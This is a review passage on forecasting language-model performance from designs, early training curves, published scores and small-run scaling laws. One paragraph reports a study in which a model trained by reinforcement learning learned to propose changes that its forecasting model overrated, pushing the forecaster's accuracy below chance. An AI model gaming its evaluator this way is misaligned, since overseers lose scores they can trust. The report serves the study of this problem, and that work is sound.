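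Cheng and colleagues also tried to predict scores on 27 individual benchmarks. They divided each benchmark's score range into four equal parts and predicted which part each design would fall in, using all the other designs. The predictor's F1 score (a measure similar to accuracy) was above 0.5 on 19 benchmarks, so they conclude that unit names can predict some abilities. This isn't strong evidence, because most designs often fall in the same part of the range. On 21 of the 27 benchmarks, the F1 score was lower than the share of designs in the most common part. Results were somewhat better when they split the designs into five groups and predicted each group from the other four.

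Scores on many of these benchmarks also varied very little between designs. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the average score was 26.1%, compared with about 26.0% for random guessing, and the standard deviation was only 0.1 points. Models this small can't do the task, so the differences between designs are probably mostly noise.

The encoding is also least informative for the newest designs. At least half of the units Genesys produced appear in only one design. When a new design introduces such a unit, Naive Bayes has no earlier results for that name and must base its prediction on the familiar units around it.

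## Predictions by language models and researchers who read the design

Someone who reads a new unit's code, instead of just its name, can work out what the unit does and guess how it will affect training. Researchers do this when they choose which experiment to run, and general-purpose language models can now do it too. Neither needs trained networks from the same search space, although both have learned from many published results.

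### Published results and leakage

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave language models descriptions of two research ideas and asked which one works better on a set of benchmarks. The frontier models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that retrieved related papers. Fine-tuning seems to help, since Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that smaller models fine-tuned on such comparisons matched or beat frontier models.

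High scores on such tests are hard to interpret because of leakage. Mule and colleagues took their outcomes from Papers with Code, a public site that collected benchmark results. A language model that saw the site or the papers during training may remember which idea performed better. Errors in the leaderboards would also carry over into the outcomes.

Researchers have worked around leakage in a few ways. Wen, Si and colleagues also tested their own system on unpublished projects. Others have created new datasets or trained new models for the test.

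### ArchitectureIQ

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) took the first of these routes in *ArchitectureIQ*. Each of their 500 questions describes a small artificial dataset, such as points on two interleaved spirals, and three recipes for training a network on it. The test-taker reads the descriptions and code and predicts which recipe will end with the lowest test loss. Most of the networks are plain multilayer networks with at most 256 units per layer, but the language questions use small transformers and recurrent networks. Every training run lasts 256 to 2,048 steps.

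Ren and colleagues trained each recipe with ten random seeds. They kept a question only if the winning recipe's worst run beat every run of the other two recipes. Noise therefore can't explain a wrong answer, but the test leaves out close comparisons, which are common in real research. When the recipes differ in architecture, the largest network has at most twice as many parameters as the smallest, so size probably helps much less here than it did in ranking transformers.

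About a third of the questions vary only the architecture, a third vary only the optimizer and its settings, and the rest vary both. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test-taker | Architecture only | Optimizer only | Both | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58 | 87 | 85 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 86 | 81 | 76.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48 | 87 | 83 | 72.2 |
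| GPT-6 Astra | 38 | 84 | 77 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 70 | 58 | 60.2 |
| Best of ten researchers | 64 | 75 | 58 | 66.0 |
| Guessing | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33.3 |

The models are much better at judging optimizers than architectures. GPT-6 Astra's 38% on the 170 architecture questions isn't clearly better than guessing. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 52%, so skill at these questions doesn't closely track general ability.

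Ren and colleagues conclude that language models are worse than the best human at judging architectures, but the evidence is thin. The ten researchers each answered only 50 questions, 22 of them about architecture, and the best one got 14 of those right (64%, though the abstract gives 65%). With so few questions, the standard error is about 10 points, so this person may be no better than Claude Opus 5. Picking the best of ten also favors whoever was lucky. The researchers averaged 51% over all questions, far below the leading models.

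Ren and colleagues also varied the number of choices, k, and found that accuracy roughly follows this formula:

accuracy = a + (1 − a)/k

Here *a* is the share of questions the model can answer, and it guesses on the rest. With three choices, an accuracy of 76% means *a* is 0.64. If the formula also holds for architecture questions alone, *a* is about 0.42 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.07 for GPT-6 Astra.

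### How far simple rules go

Many of the optimizer questions depend on how far each optimizer can move the weights before training stops. While answering practice questions, Claude Opus 5 used one rule to compare Adam with Adagrad, an older optimizer whose steps shrink over time. With learning rate η and T steps, Adam moves a weight by a total of roughly ηT, while Adagrad moves it by at most about 2η√T. For η = 0.001 and T = 1,024, that is about 1.02 for Adam and 0.064 for Adagrad. Adam moves the weight about 16 times as far, so it will usually have the lower loss at the end of such a short run.

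A list of 20 such rules raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 68% on a subset of 50 questions. The list made no consistent difference to Claude Opus 5's accuracy, presumably because its training had already covered most of the rules. Rules like these are less useful for forecasting a large language model's performance, because its developers will have tuned the learning rate and trained the model for far longer.

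A conventional predictor did nearly as well as the best language models. Ren and colleagues encoded each question as 87 features describing the dataset, architecture, optimizer and training budget, and a logistic regression on these features scored 74.2%. Only two of the 16 language models did better, by about 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The regression learned from other questions of the same kind, whereas the language models had no examples. A set of hand-written rules based on the effective learning rate reached 78.2%, but they were still developing the rules on these questions, so that figure is probably a little too high.

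The models did worst when the answer depended on the data. Ren and colleagues built 52 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair have the same three recipes but different datasets, chosen so that the winning recipe changes. Someone who ignores the dataset will give the same answer to both questions and can be right at most half the time. The four models they tested scored 46 to 50% and changed their answer on only 6 to 23% of the pairs.

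A second set of such pairs includes one in which the recipes differ only in architecture and each token in the data depends on the one before it. Making the next token more predictable was enough to change which architecture won. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on this second set, with 52%, but it got both halves right in only 3 of 25 pairs, about what guessing would give.

Pairs like these are rare under the strict rule for accepting a winner, so ignoring the dataset usually makes little difference on this benchmark. It could matter much more for predicting capabilities, because training data strongly influences what a language model can do.

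### Changes to real training recipes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested predictions about language models. They changed existing training recipes and measured how much each change helped or hurt. The changes range from learning-rate schedules to new architectures, and the experiments took about 172,000 GPU hours. They ran all the experiments themselves, so a language model can't have read the results, although it may well have read about the techniques.

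The forecaster, Claude Opus 5, reads the original recipe and the proposed change and predicts the gain. For pretraining, the gain is the reduction in bits per byte, a version of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Wang and colleagues tested 71 changes on each of five small models with roughly 100 to 190 million parameters. They compared forecasts made with no records of past experiments to forecasts made with 244 records from the other four models. They also gave those records to a nearest-neighbor predictor, which averages the results of the most similar past changes. The figures are Spearman's rho:

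| Model being changed | Claude, no records | Claude, records from other models | Nearest neighbors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo3-100M | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| OLMo3-190M | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Marin | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Nanochat | 0.57 | 0.71 | −0.17 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

Claude's rho of 0.63 with no past results is impressive, and its predictions seem to involve some understanding of the recipe. For example, one proposed change was a variant of the Muon optimizer. Similar changes had mostly helped the other models, so the nearest-neighbor predictor predicted a gain of 0.018. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Claude had predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035.

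Records from other models improved the ranking more than they improved the predicted values. The mean absolute error fell only from 0.0131 to 0.0122 bits per byte, and it rose slightly on OLMo3-190M. The two OLMo3 models are closely related, so the test of transfer is not very demanding for them.

Records from the same model helped more. On OLMo3-100M, the correlations of 13 language models ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them. Letting Claude reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. Ren and colleagues also found little benefit from longer reasoning, but ten worked examples didn't reliably help in their test either. This is probably because their examples involved unrelated datasets, while Wang and colleagues supplied hundreds of results from the recipe in question.

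Two of the other experiments come closer to predicting capabilities. One applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model and measured its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Claude's predictions of how each change would affect the score were off by an average of 6.0 percentage points without records and 4.2 with 34 records. In the other experiment, which trained a smaller model to solve competition mathematics, the error fell from 1.6 to 0.9 points. These forecasts start from a model whose score is known, so they are much easier than predicting a new model's score.

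### When designers follow the predictions

A forecaster's accuracy can fall once people or other AI systems start choosing designs because it rates them highly. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to teach the language model Qwen3.8-27B to propose improvements to small language models. Testing every proposal by training a model would have been far too expensive, so they rewarded each proposal according to the gain that GPT-6 Sol predicted after reading 100 records of real experiments.

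Lin and colleagues then ran some of the proposals on models of 153 to 486 million parameters that were not among the training tasks, and checked how often the predictions put two proposals in the right order. The predictions were right 72% of the time after 16 steps of reinforcement learning, but 37% of the time after 128 steps, which is worse than guessing. Qwen had learned to make proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. For example, GPT-6 Sol predicted that one optimizer change would help Nanochat, but the change did harm, and the share of Nanochat proposals that included it rose from 30% to 79%.

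To fix this, Lin and colleagues periodically ran some of the highest-rated proposals and added the results to the records. With these updates, accuracy stayed between 61 and 69%. The versions with and without updates judged different proposals, but Lin and colleagues also tested both sets of records on the same proposals after 96 steps. Accuracy was 61% with the updated records and 46% with the original ones.

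Even predictions this rough can be useful. The trained Qwen's proposals reduced bits per byte by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.007 for GPT-6 Sol's proposals. But a forecaster that is accurate on past designs may be inaccurate on a new one, particularly if someone picked the new design because of its forecast.

### Forecasts from the first fifth of a run

Zhao and colleagues also asked general-purpose language models to forecast the rest of a run from its first 20%, the same task they had trained small models to do. The test covers 682 public runs, and the models receive each run's settings, a description and parts of the code as well as the start of the curve. These forecasts are made during training, but they give some idea of how much the design helps prediction once part of the curve is known.

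To calculate the skill score, Zhao and colleagues divide the forecast's error on each run by the error from simply repeating the last observed value. They then take the geometric mean of these ratios and subtract it from 1. Suppose the ratios on two runs are 0.25 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, so the skill is 0.39. (The full score also gives equal weight to each source of runs.) These are the results for two of the strongest language models and LC-PFN, the best method that looks only at the curve:

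| Runs | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | LC-PFN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining loss | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | about 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly rewards | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Community runs of mixed kinds | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

On pretraining runs, the language models do about as well as a method that uses no information about the design. Their advantage is larger on reward curves, which are so noisy that repeating the last value is a good forecast.

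Zhao and colleagues also removed the settings, descriptions and code to see how much they contributed. On loss curves, adding the settings changed skill by less than 0.02 for most of the stronger models. Adding everything else had mixed effects, and it lowered Claude Opus 5's skill on fine-tuning runs by 0.19 compared with the curve alone. Replacing a run's description with that of a different run from the same source barely changed the error of the two models they tried. So the models mostly used the text to recognize the kind of run, and the early curve already reflected most of what was particular to that run.

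Knowing the design helps prediction more when its effects haven't yet appeared in the visible part of the curve. In pretraining runs where the learning rate was still warming up for at least half of the visible curve, the full description cut three models' prediction error by about 30 to 35%. On reinforcement learning runs, it raised Claude Opus 5's skill from 0.33 to 0.43.

Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models to test this directly. Half of the runs included a code change that stopped updating the token vectors at step 150, after the visible part of the loss curve. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run with the lower loss at the end of the visible part was right 46% of the time.

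But all 36 pairs test the same change, with different seeds, learning rates and schedules, so a forecaster who guesses once that freezing part of a model will hurt it gets all 36 right. More impressively, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that loss would increase by 0.098, close to the measured 0.116. On 33 pairs that differed in how long the learning rate took to fall at the end of training, Claude was right 73% of the time.

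No method reliably warned of runs that would later fail, for example because the loss jumped and never recovered. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 100 failed runs and 200 healthy ones. When they allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the language models caught 22 to 36% of the failures and a simple statistical model of the curve caught 41%. (A threshold on one logged quantity caught 51%, but that quantity was also part of how they had defined many of the failures.)

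### Forecasts with no curve at all

In a smaller test, Zhao and colleagues hid the entire curve, so the task was a true forecast before training. They had GPT-5.6 Sol predict the final losses of 100 pretraining and fine-tuning runs, 20 from each of five groups, and compared the predictions with the real losses. Spearman's rho within each group was between 0.61 and 0.82. These figures are uncertain because each group has only 20 runs, and the 95% interval for the lowest rho is 0.22 to 0.86. Model size and the amount of training vary in many of these runs, so some of the correlation probably comes from applying the general rule that larger models and longer training reduce loss.

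The predicted values were much less accurate. On another set of 100 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's error without seeing any of the curve was 1.32 times that of a baseline that waits for 20% of the run and repeats the last value. Using the group's average curve gave an error 1.53 times the baseline's, so reading the design helped only modestly. When GPT-5.6 Sol could see the first 20% of the curve, its error fell to 0.39 times the baseline's.

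These runs are public, so leakage is possible here too. Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the models forecast newer community runs worse than older ones, but they don't know exactly when the models' training data ends. The check also covered forecasts made with part of the curve, where having memorized the result would help less.

The form of the description can greatly affect accuracy. In another test, Zhao and colleagues gave the models two finished curves and two sets of settings and asked which settings produced which curve. The strongest models were right 82 to 86% of the time. But for runs from a speed competition that differed in their implementation of the optimizer or schedule, every model performed at chance when given only the settings. Adding the differences between the two training scripts raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy to 88%. A predictor such as NCPL, which takes a fixed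 list of settings as input, would be unable to tell those runs apart.

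## Regressions across released open-weight models

Researchers who can't train models can still use what developers have published about existing ones. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, come with a configuration file that lists the architecture, and many have a paper that describes the training data. Public leaderboards list benchmark scores. A regression on these records can predict scores directly, without first predicting pretraining loss. But the models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused which result.

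### Design choices of 92 base models

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, assembled such records for 92 base models (models without post-training) with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They described each model by about 50 features of three kinds:

- Architecture: parameter count, hidden size, number of attention heads, and the types of attention, normalization and position encoding, among others.
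- Data: the number of training tokens and the percentages of web pages, code, books, reference works, academic text and English.
- The model's own writing: properties of 5,000 to 10,000 texts that the model produced from an empty prompt, such as the share that look like web pages.

They added the third kind because many developers don't publish their data mix. How well the generated texts substitute for the published mix depends on the type of data. For models trained on three public datasets, the correlation between a data type's share of the generated text and its true share of the training data was 0.92 for web text but only 0.37 for books.

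For each benchmark, Liu and colleagues fitted XGBoost with three-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the models into three groups and predicting each group from the other two. They began with parameter count and training tokens, then kept adding whichever feature reduced the error most until nothing helped. These are some of the mean absolute errors, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Guessing the median | Parameters and tokens | All selected features |
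| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| MMLU, five-shot (exam questions) | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

The extra features lowered the error on all 13 tests, by 3 to 28%, but parameter and token counts lowered it more. On MMLU, those counts cut the error by more than 8 points, and the extra features cut it by another 0.43 points.

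Even these modest gains may be overestimated. Liu and colleagues added a feature to the predictor only if it lowered the error, and they don't describe holding any models out of this selection, so the larger set of features was almost certain to do better. Their significance tests give p-values as low as 3 × 10^-22, but the tests use 50 random splits of the same 92 models. They show that the gain doesn't depend on a lucky split, but provide little evidence about whether it would carry over to other models.

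Another problem for forecasting is that some predictors use features measured from text the model generates, which are unavailable before the model is trained. This is true for 6 of the 13 tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. The predictors for HumanEval and Lambada use only features that a developer would know in advance.

### Data composition and architecture

The share of code in the training data was the most frequently selected feature after parameters and tokens, appearing on 7 of the 13 tests. On Lambada, the whole gain came from this share and one architectural feature, whether attention and the MLP run in parallel or in sequence. Eleven of the 92 models belong to Salesforce's CodeGen family, and several others also specialize in code. A predictor given only parameter and token counts can't distinguish these from general-purpose models, so much of the gain probably comes from identifying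 the code-specialized models. A higher share of code was associated with better HumanEval scores, but above roughly 20 to 25% it was associated with worse scores on language tasks.

Liu and colleagues found only small effects of architecture apart from size. For each benchmark, they compared models that have a given feature with all the others, adjusting for parameters and tokens. They then corrected for the tendency of noisy results to look large. These are the effects on accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1:

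| Feature | Corrected effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotary position embeddings (one way of encoding token positions) | 0.015 | 0.009 to 0.022 |
| RMSNorm (a simplified normalization step) | 0.023 | 0.009 to 0.038 |
| Grouped-query attention | 0.034 | 0.006 to 0.063 |

These numbers probably overstate the features' effects. Llama 3 and many other recent models have all three features, but they also benefit from better data and training methods. The estimate for grouped-query attention is the hardest to trust. Developers use it to save memory, and it was one of the choices that hurt long-context performance in the controlled runs of Bertsch and colleagues. In this regression, it may mostly indicate that a model is recent.

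The findings about data are easier to check, and Liu and colleagues did check them. They trained models with 460 million parameters and identical architectures on different mixes of a public dataset, for 10 billion tokens each. These are the losses for the runs that varied the share of code:

| Share of code | HumanEval loss | Lambada loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.533 | 3.406 |
| 20% | 1.350 | 3.419 |
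| 25% | 1.331 | 3.426 |
| 30% | 1.331 | 3.426 |

Both columns move in the predicted direction, although the change on Lambada is tiny. The regression also suggested that about 8% code is best for language tasks alone, but every run had at least 10% code, so these runs can't confirm it.

A second set of runs tested whether web text makes models less truthful. TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 28.9% to 28.0% as the share of web text rose from 30% to 90%. With 817 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points, so the drop could easily be noise. On a loss-based version of the test, the model with 50% web text did best. None of the runs changed the architecture, so they do not test the estimates in the previous table.

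### Relatives on both sides of the split

The cross-validation is also easier than forecasting a new model. Seventeen of the 92 models belong to EleutherAI's Pythia family, including eight pairs of equal size whose training data differ only in whether EleutherAI removed duplicate documents. Liu and colleagues don't describe keeping families together when they split the models. In a random three-way split, if one model of a pair is in the test set, its twin is in the training set about two-thirds of the time, and some other Pythia model nearly always is. The reported errors therefore mostly describe how well the predictor handles models from families it has already trained on. The errors would probably be larger for a new design, but nobody has measured how much larger.

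Selective release is harder to fix. Developers are more likely to release a model that turned out well, so the regression data include few of the bad outcomes of a design choice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their correction for noisy results can't recover designs that nobody trained or reported.

They also warn that XGBoost can't extrapolate beyond the range of its data, which covers models with roughly 10 million to 100 billion parameters trained on 50 billion to 3 trillion tokens. The dataset leaves out sparse-expert models and architectures other than the transformer. It also leaves out post-trained models, and therefore essentially every chatbot that people use.

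### Predicting from a model's other scores

Most other regressions of this kind use a model's family or its other test results as inputs, and their reported accuracy is often much higher. They can forecast an untrained model's capabilities only if those inputs are available before training.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, used 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by researchers. Each record gives the model's family, its parameter count, the task, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the score. When they held back random records, a small neural network reached an R² above 0.95, but its training data may have included the same model's score on the same task with one more example in the prompt. R² fell to 0.86 when they made prediction harder by holding back all of a family's results on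 a set of tasks and removing other families' results on those tasks from the test.

 Even then, the training data included the family's scores on other tasks and other families' scores on the same tasks.

A model's family and parameter count are known before training, but the family's name doesn't help the network make predictions until some member of the family has been tested. Ye and colleagues say that their experiments mostly interpolate. The network did nearly as well on tasks where ability appears suddenly at some size (an R² of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the rest), probably because its training data included similar records that showed the jump. It also predicted some jumps that never happened.

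Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use a model's scores on standard benchmarks to predict harder tasks:

1. Collect the scores of many models on eight common benchmarks.
2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models, to reduce each model's scores to three numbers, S1, S2 and S3.
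3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the weaker models' results on the harder task: accuracy = σ(b1·S1 + b2·S2 + b3·S3 + a). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which keeps the result between 0 and 1.
4. Use the curve to predict the stronger models' accuracy.

Across 77 base models from 21 families, the three numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and tested them on 30 larger ones. The curves predicted several abilities that are said to emerge suddenly, including unscrambling words, and did so well even when the weaker models scored only slightly better than chance. Ruan and colleagues published the fitted curves in May 2024, and the predictions later held up on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

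This is good evidence that capabilities rise and fall together, but the inputs are the finished model's own scores. Predictions from training compute, which a forecaster could know in advance, had much larger errors on the same tasks because model families differ in how much capability they get from a given amount of compute. Within a family, the first number rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), but each family has its own line.

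### What design factors add without any scores

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of input directly in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*. They borrowed their method from recommender systems, which predict a user's rating of an item from the ratings of similar users. They treated models as users and tasks as items. Their data cover 72 models and 29 tasks, with scores for 56% of the model-task pairs.

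A neural network given only the identities of the model and task had a mean absolute error of 8.9 points on a 100-point scale. Adding design factors, such as parameter count, batch size and context length, lowered the error to 7.9. With the design factors alone, the error was 8.6. This is limited evidence that scores can be forecast before training, because the factors include the model's family and the random split leaves other scores from the same models in the training data.

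A second test, predicting the scores of large models such as Llama 2 70B, was closer to real forecasting. The collaborative method did better than an ordinary scaling law when it had the target model's scores on two tasks, but had higher squared error when it had none. The paper's abstract presents the method as better than scaling laws, but in this test that was true only for models that had already been trained.

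### From a small sibling to a larger one

The method in this group that comes closest to a forecast before training is Sloth. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, predict a large model's scores from its planned size, its planned number of training tokens and the scores of a smaller model in the same family. They assume that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and instruction following, determine all the benchmark scores. For a model with s parameters and t training tokens, each skill follows this formula:

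skill = a + b1·log s + b2·log t + b3·log s·log t

Every family has the same three b values but its own value of a. The score on each benchmark is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the skills.

Suppose that guessing scores zero on a benchmark, and that moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 1 to the input of the sigmoid curve σ. A family whose small model scores 50% starts at 0, so its large model should reach σ(1), or 73%. A family whose small model scores 30% starts at −0.85, so its large model should reach σ(0.15), or 54%. One small model is enough to set a family's starting point because all the families share the same slopes.

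Maia Polo and colleagues tested their scaling law, Sloth, on 12 benchmarks, holding out all but the smallest model of one family at a time. When they tested on a base model, they also kept its instruction-tuned version out of the training data, and vice versa, which makes the test stricter than Liu and colleagues' random splits. Sloth's errors were often lower than those of scaling laws based on compute alone. It also predicted the HumanEval scores of Llama 3 70B fairly well without using that model's results.

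All the inputs can be available before the large model is trained, but someone has to train a smaller model from the same family first. The formula has no input for attention type, normalization or data mix, so their effects are all included in *a*, along with those of post-training. Nobody can calculate *a* from the design, much as ArchSpace needs new runs to find the coefficients of a new architecture. A version with the same *a* for every family doesn't need the smaller model and worked about as well on some benchmarks, but like the Chinchilla formula, it gives the same prediction for two designs with equal size and data.

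### Newer models and sparse experts

Studies from 2026 cover more recent models, including post-trained ones, but describe them with even fewer features. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) regressed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against training compute, release period and developer. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all the models. Depending on the sample, 32 to 47% of the variation was specific to individual models and not explained by any of the three factors.

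After adjusting for developer and release period, models from major developers at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, so a 41-fold difference adds about 1.27, enough to raise a score from 40% to 70%. Architecture may explain part of this gap, but so may data, fine-tuning and specialization, and the regression can't separate them.

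*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) predicts an upper limit on scores instead, because individual models vary so much. It uses about 7,000 models, including newer families such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, to estimate the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below at each level of pretraining compute. At 10^24 operations, the estimated limit is 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

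Zhang and colleagues fitted upper limits on benchmark scores at a given amount of compute to older models, then checked them on models from the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the limit was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, too many newer models exceeded the limit because training methods had improved. The check is also fairly lenient, since a flat limit that ignores compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the fitted limit. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of architecture could also raise the limits, and that they would learn this only after such models appeared.

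Factual knowledge seems to depend less on when a model came out. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions about increasingly obscure facts. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of parameter count (R² = 0.91), and newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size. Part of this regularity comes from the test's design, because Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one answered correctly.

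Some of the models use sparse experts, so a forecaster has to choose whether to count all their parameters or only those that process a given token. The total predicted factual accuracy better (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41). In Tay and colleagues' experiments, however, the total parameter count greatly overstated how well the Switch Transformer predicted text. The right measure of size for a sparse-expert model therefore seems to depend on the capability being forecast.

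## Developers' forecasts of benchmark scores from smaller runs

Sloth needs one small model from the same family as its target, but a developer can train dozens with the design, data and code planned for the large model. Forecasts from these runs use about the best information available before training, yet many still go wrong in converting the predicted loss into a benchmark score. A predictor built from architecture encodings would have to make the same conversion, even if it predicted the loss exactly.

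### GPT-4

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. It fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss and C is training compute, to smaller models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. GPT-4's loss is almost exactly on the curve in the published chart, though OpenAI gives no figure for the error.

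OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, the set of programming problems, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. The formula was:

−(mean of log pass rate) = α × C^−k

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered forecasts of its pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

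This result is impressive, but it covers only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI left out the others because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined, so the forecast doesn't apply to problems that small models can't solve at all. OpenAI also forecast the mean log pass rate, while people usually quote the average pass rate. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same mean log pass rate as two problems at 30% each, but their average pass rate is 50% rather than 30%.

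OpenAI gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the task is to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its expected value. In all the worked examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. In the test question, a good bet loses or a bad one wins, so a model that has learned to judge by the outcome gets it wrong. Accuracy fell as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

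Compute is the only input to either formula. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or architecture, so outsiders can't tell how closely the small models resembled it.

### Llama 3 and model ladders

Meta forecast the benchmark accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters) in two steps. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta first used models trained with up to 10^22 operations to relate training compute to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. The large model used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 3,800 times as many as the largest small run. Meta reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. The paper gives no number for the error and shows no forecast for any other benchmark.

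The second step also used Llama 2 models, which were trained with far more compute than the small runs, so the upper part of the curve came from existing large models. This is reasonable because Llama 3's architecture is close to Llama 2's, but a developer with a new kind of architecture would have no similar large models to use.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, give errors for eight benchmarks. Their "ladder" consists of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths for each size. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute of the two targets. The method has two steps:

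1. Fit the Chinchilla formula to the task loss, which is the loss on the correct answers in bits per byte.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder runs.

These are the absolute errors in percentage points:

| Benchmark | 7B model | 13B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
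| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The forecasts in the first four rows are very accurate. But ARC-Challenge, the one benchmark for which Meta published a forecast, has the largest error in the table, so forecasting a benchmark accurately for one model family doesn't guarantee accuracy for another.

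Bhagia and colleagues suggest a way to tell in advance which forecasts to trust. They measured how much each task's loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of a ladder model. This fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the second step's error for the 7B model. Most of that correlation comes from WinoGrande, which they had left out of the main tests because it was noisy. For the other nine tasks, the correlation works out at about 0.33, so the fluctuation is only a rough guide.

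The ladder models differ in architecture from the targets only in width, depth and the relative size of the feed-forward layers. Neither this test nor Meta's shows whether a curve fitted to one design would work for another.

### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in score

The curve that Bhagia and colleagues fitted for HellaSwag is:

accuracy = 0.99 − 0.73 / (1 + e^(−12.74 × (L − 0.77)))

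L is the task loss. Suppose a forecast of L is too low by 0.02. The effect depends on where the model is on the curve:

| Actual loss | Forecast loss | Accuracy at actual loss | Accuracy at forecast loss | Error in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.10 | 1.08 | 27.1% | 27.4% | 0.3 |
| 0.78 | 0.76 | 60.2% | 64.8% | 4.6 |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 96.1% | 96.7% | 0.6 |

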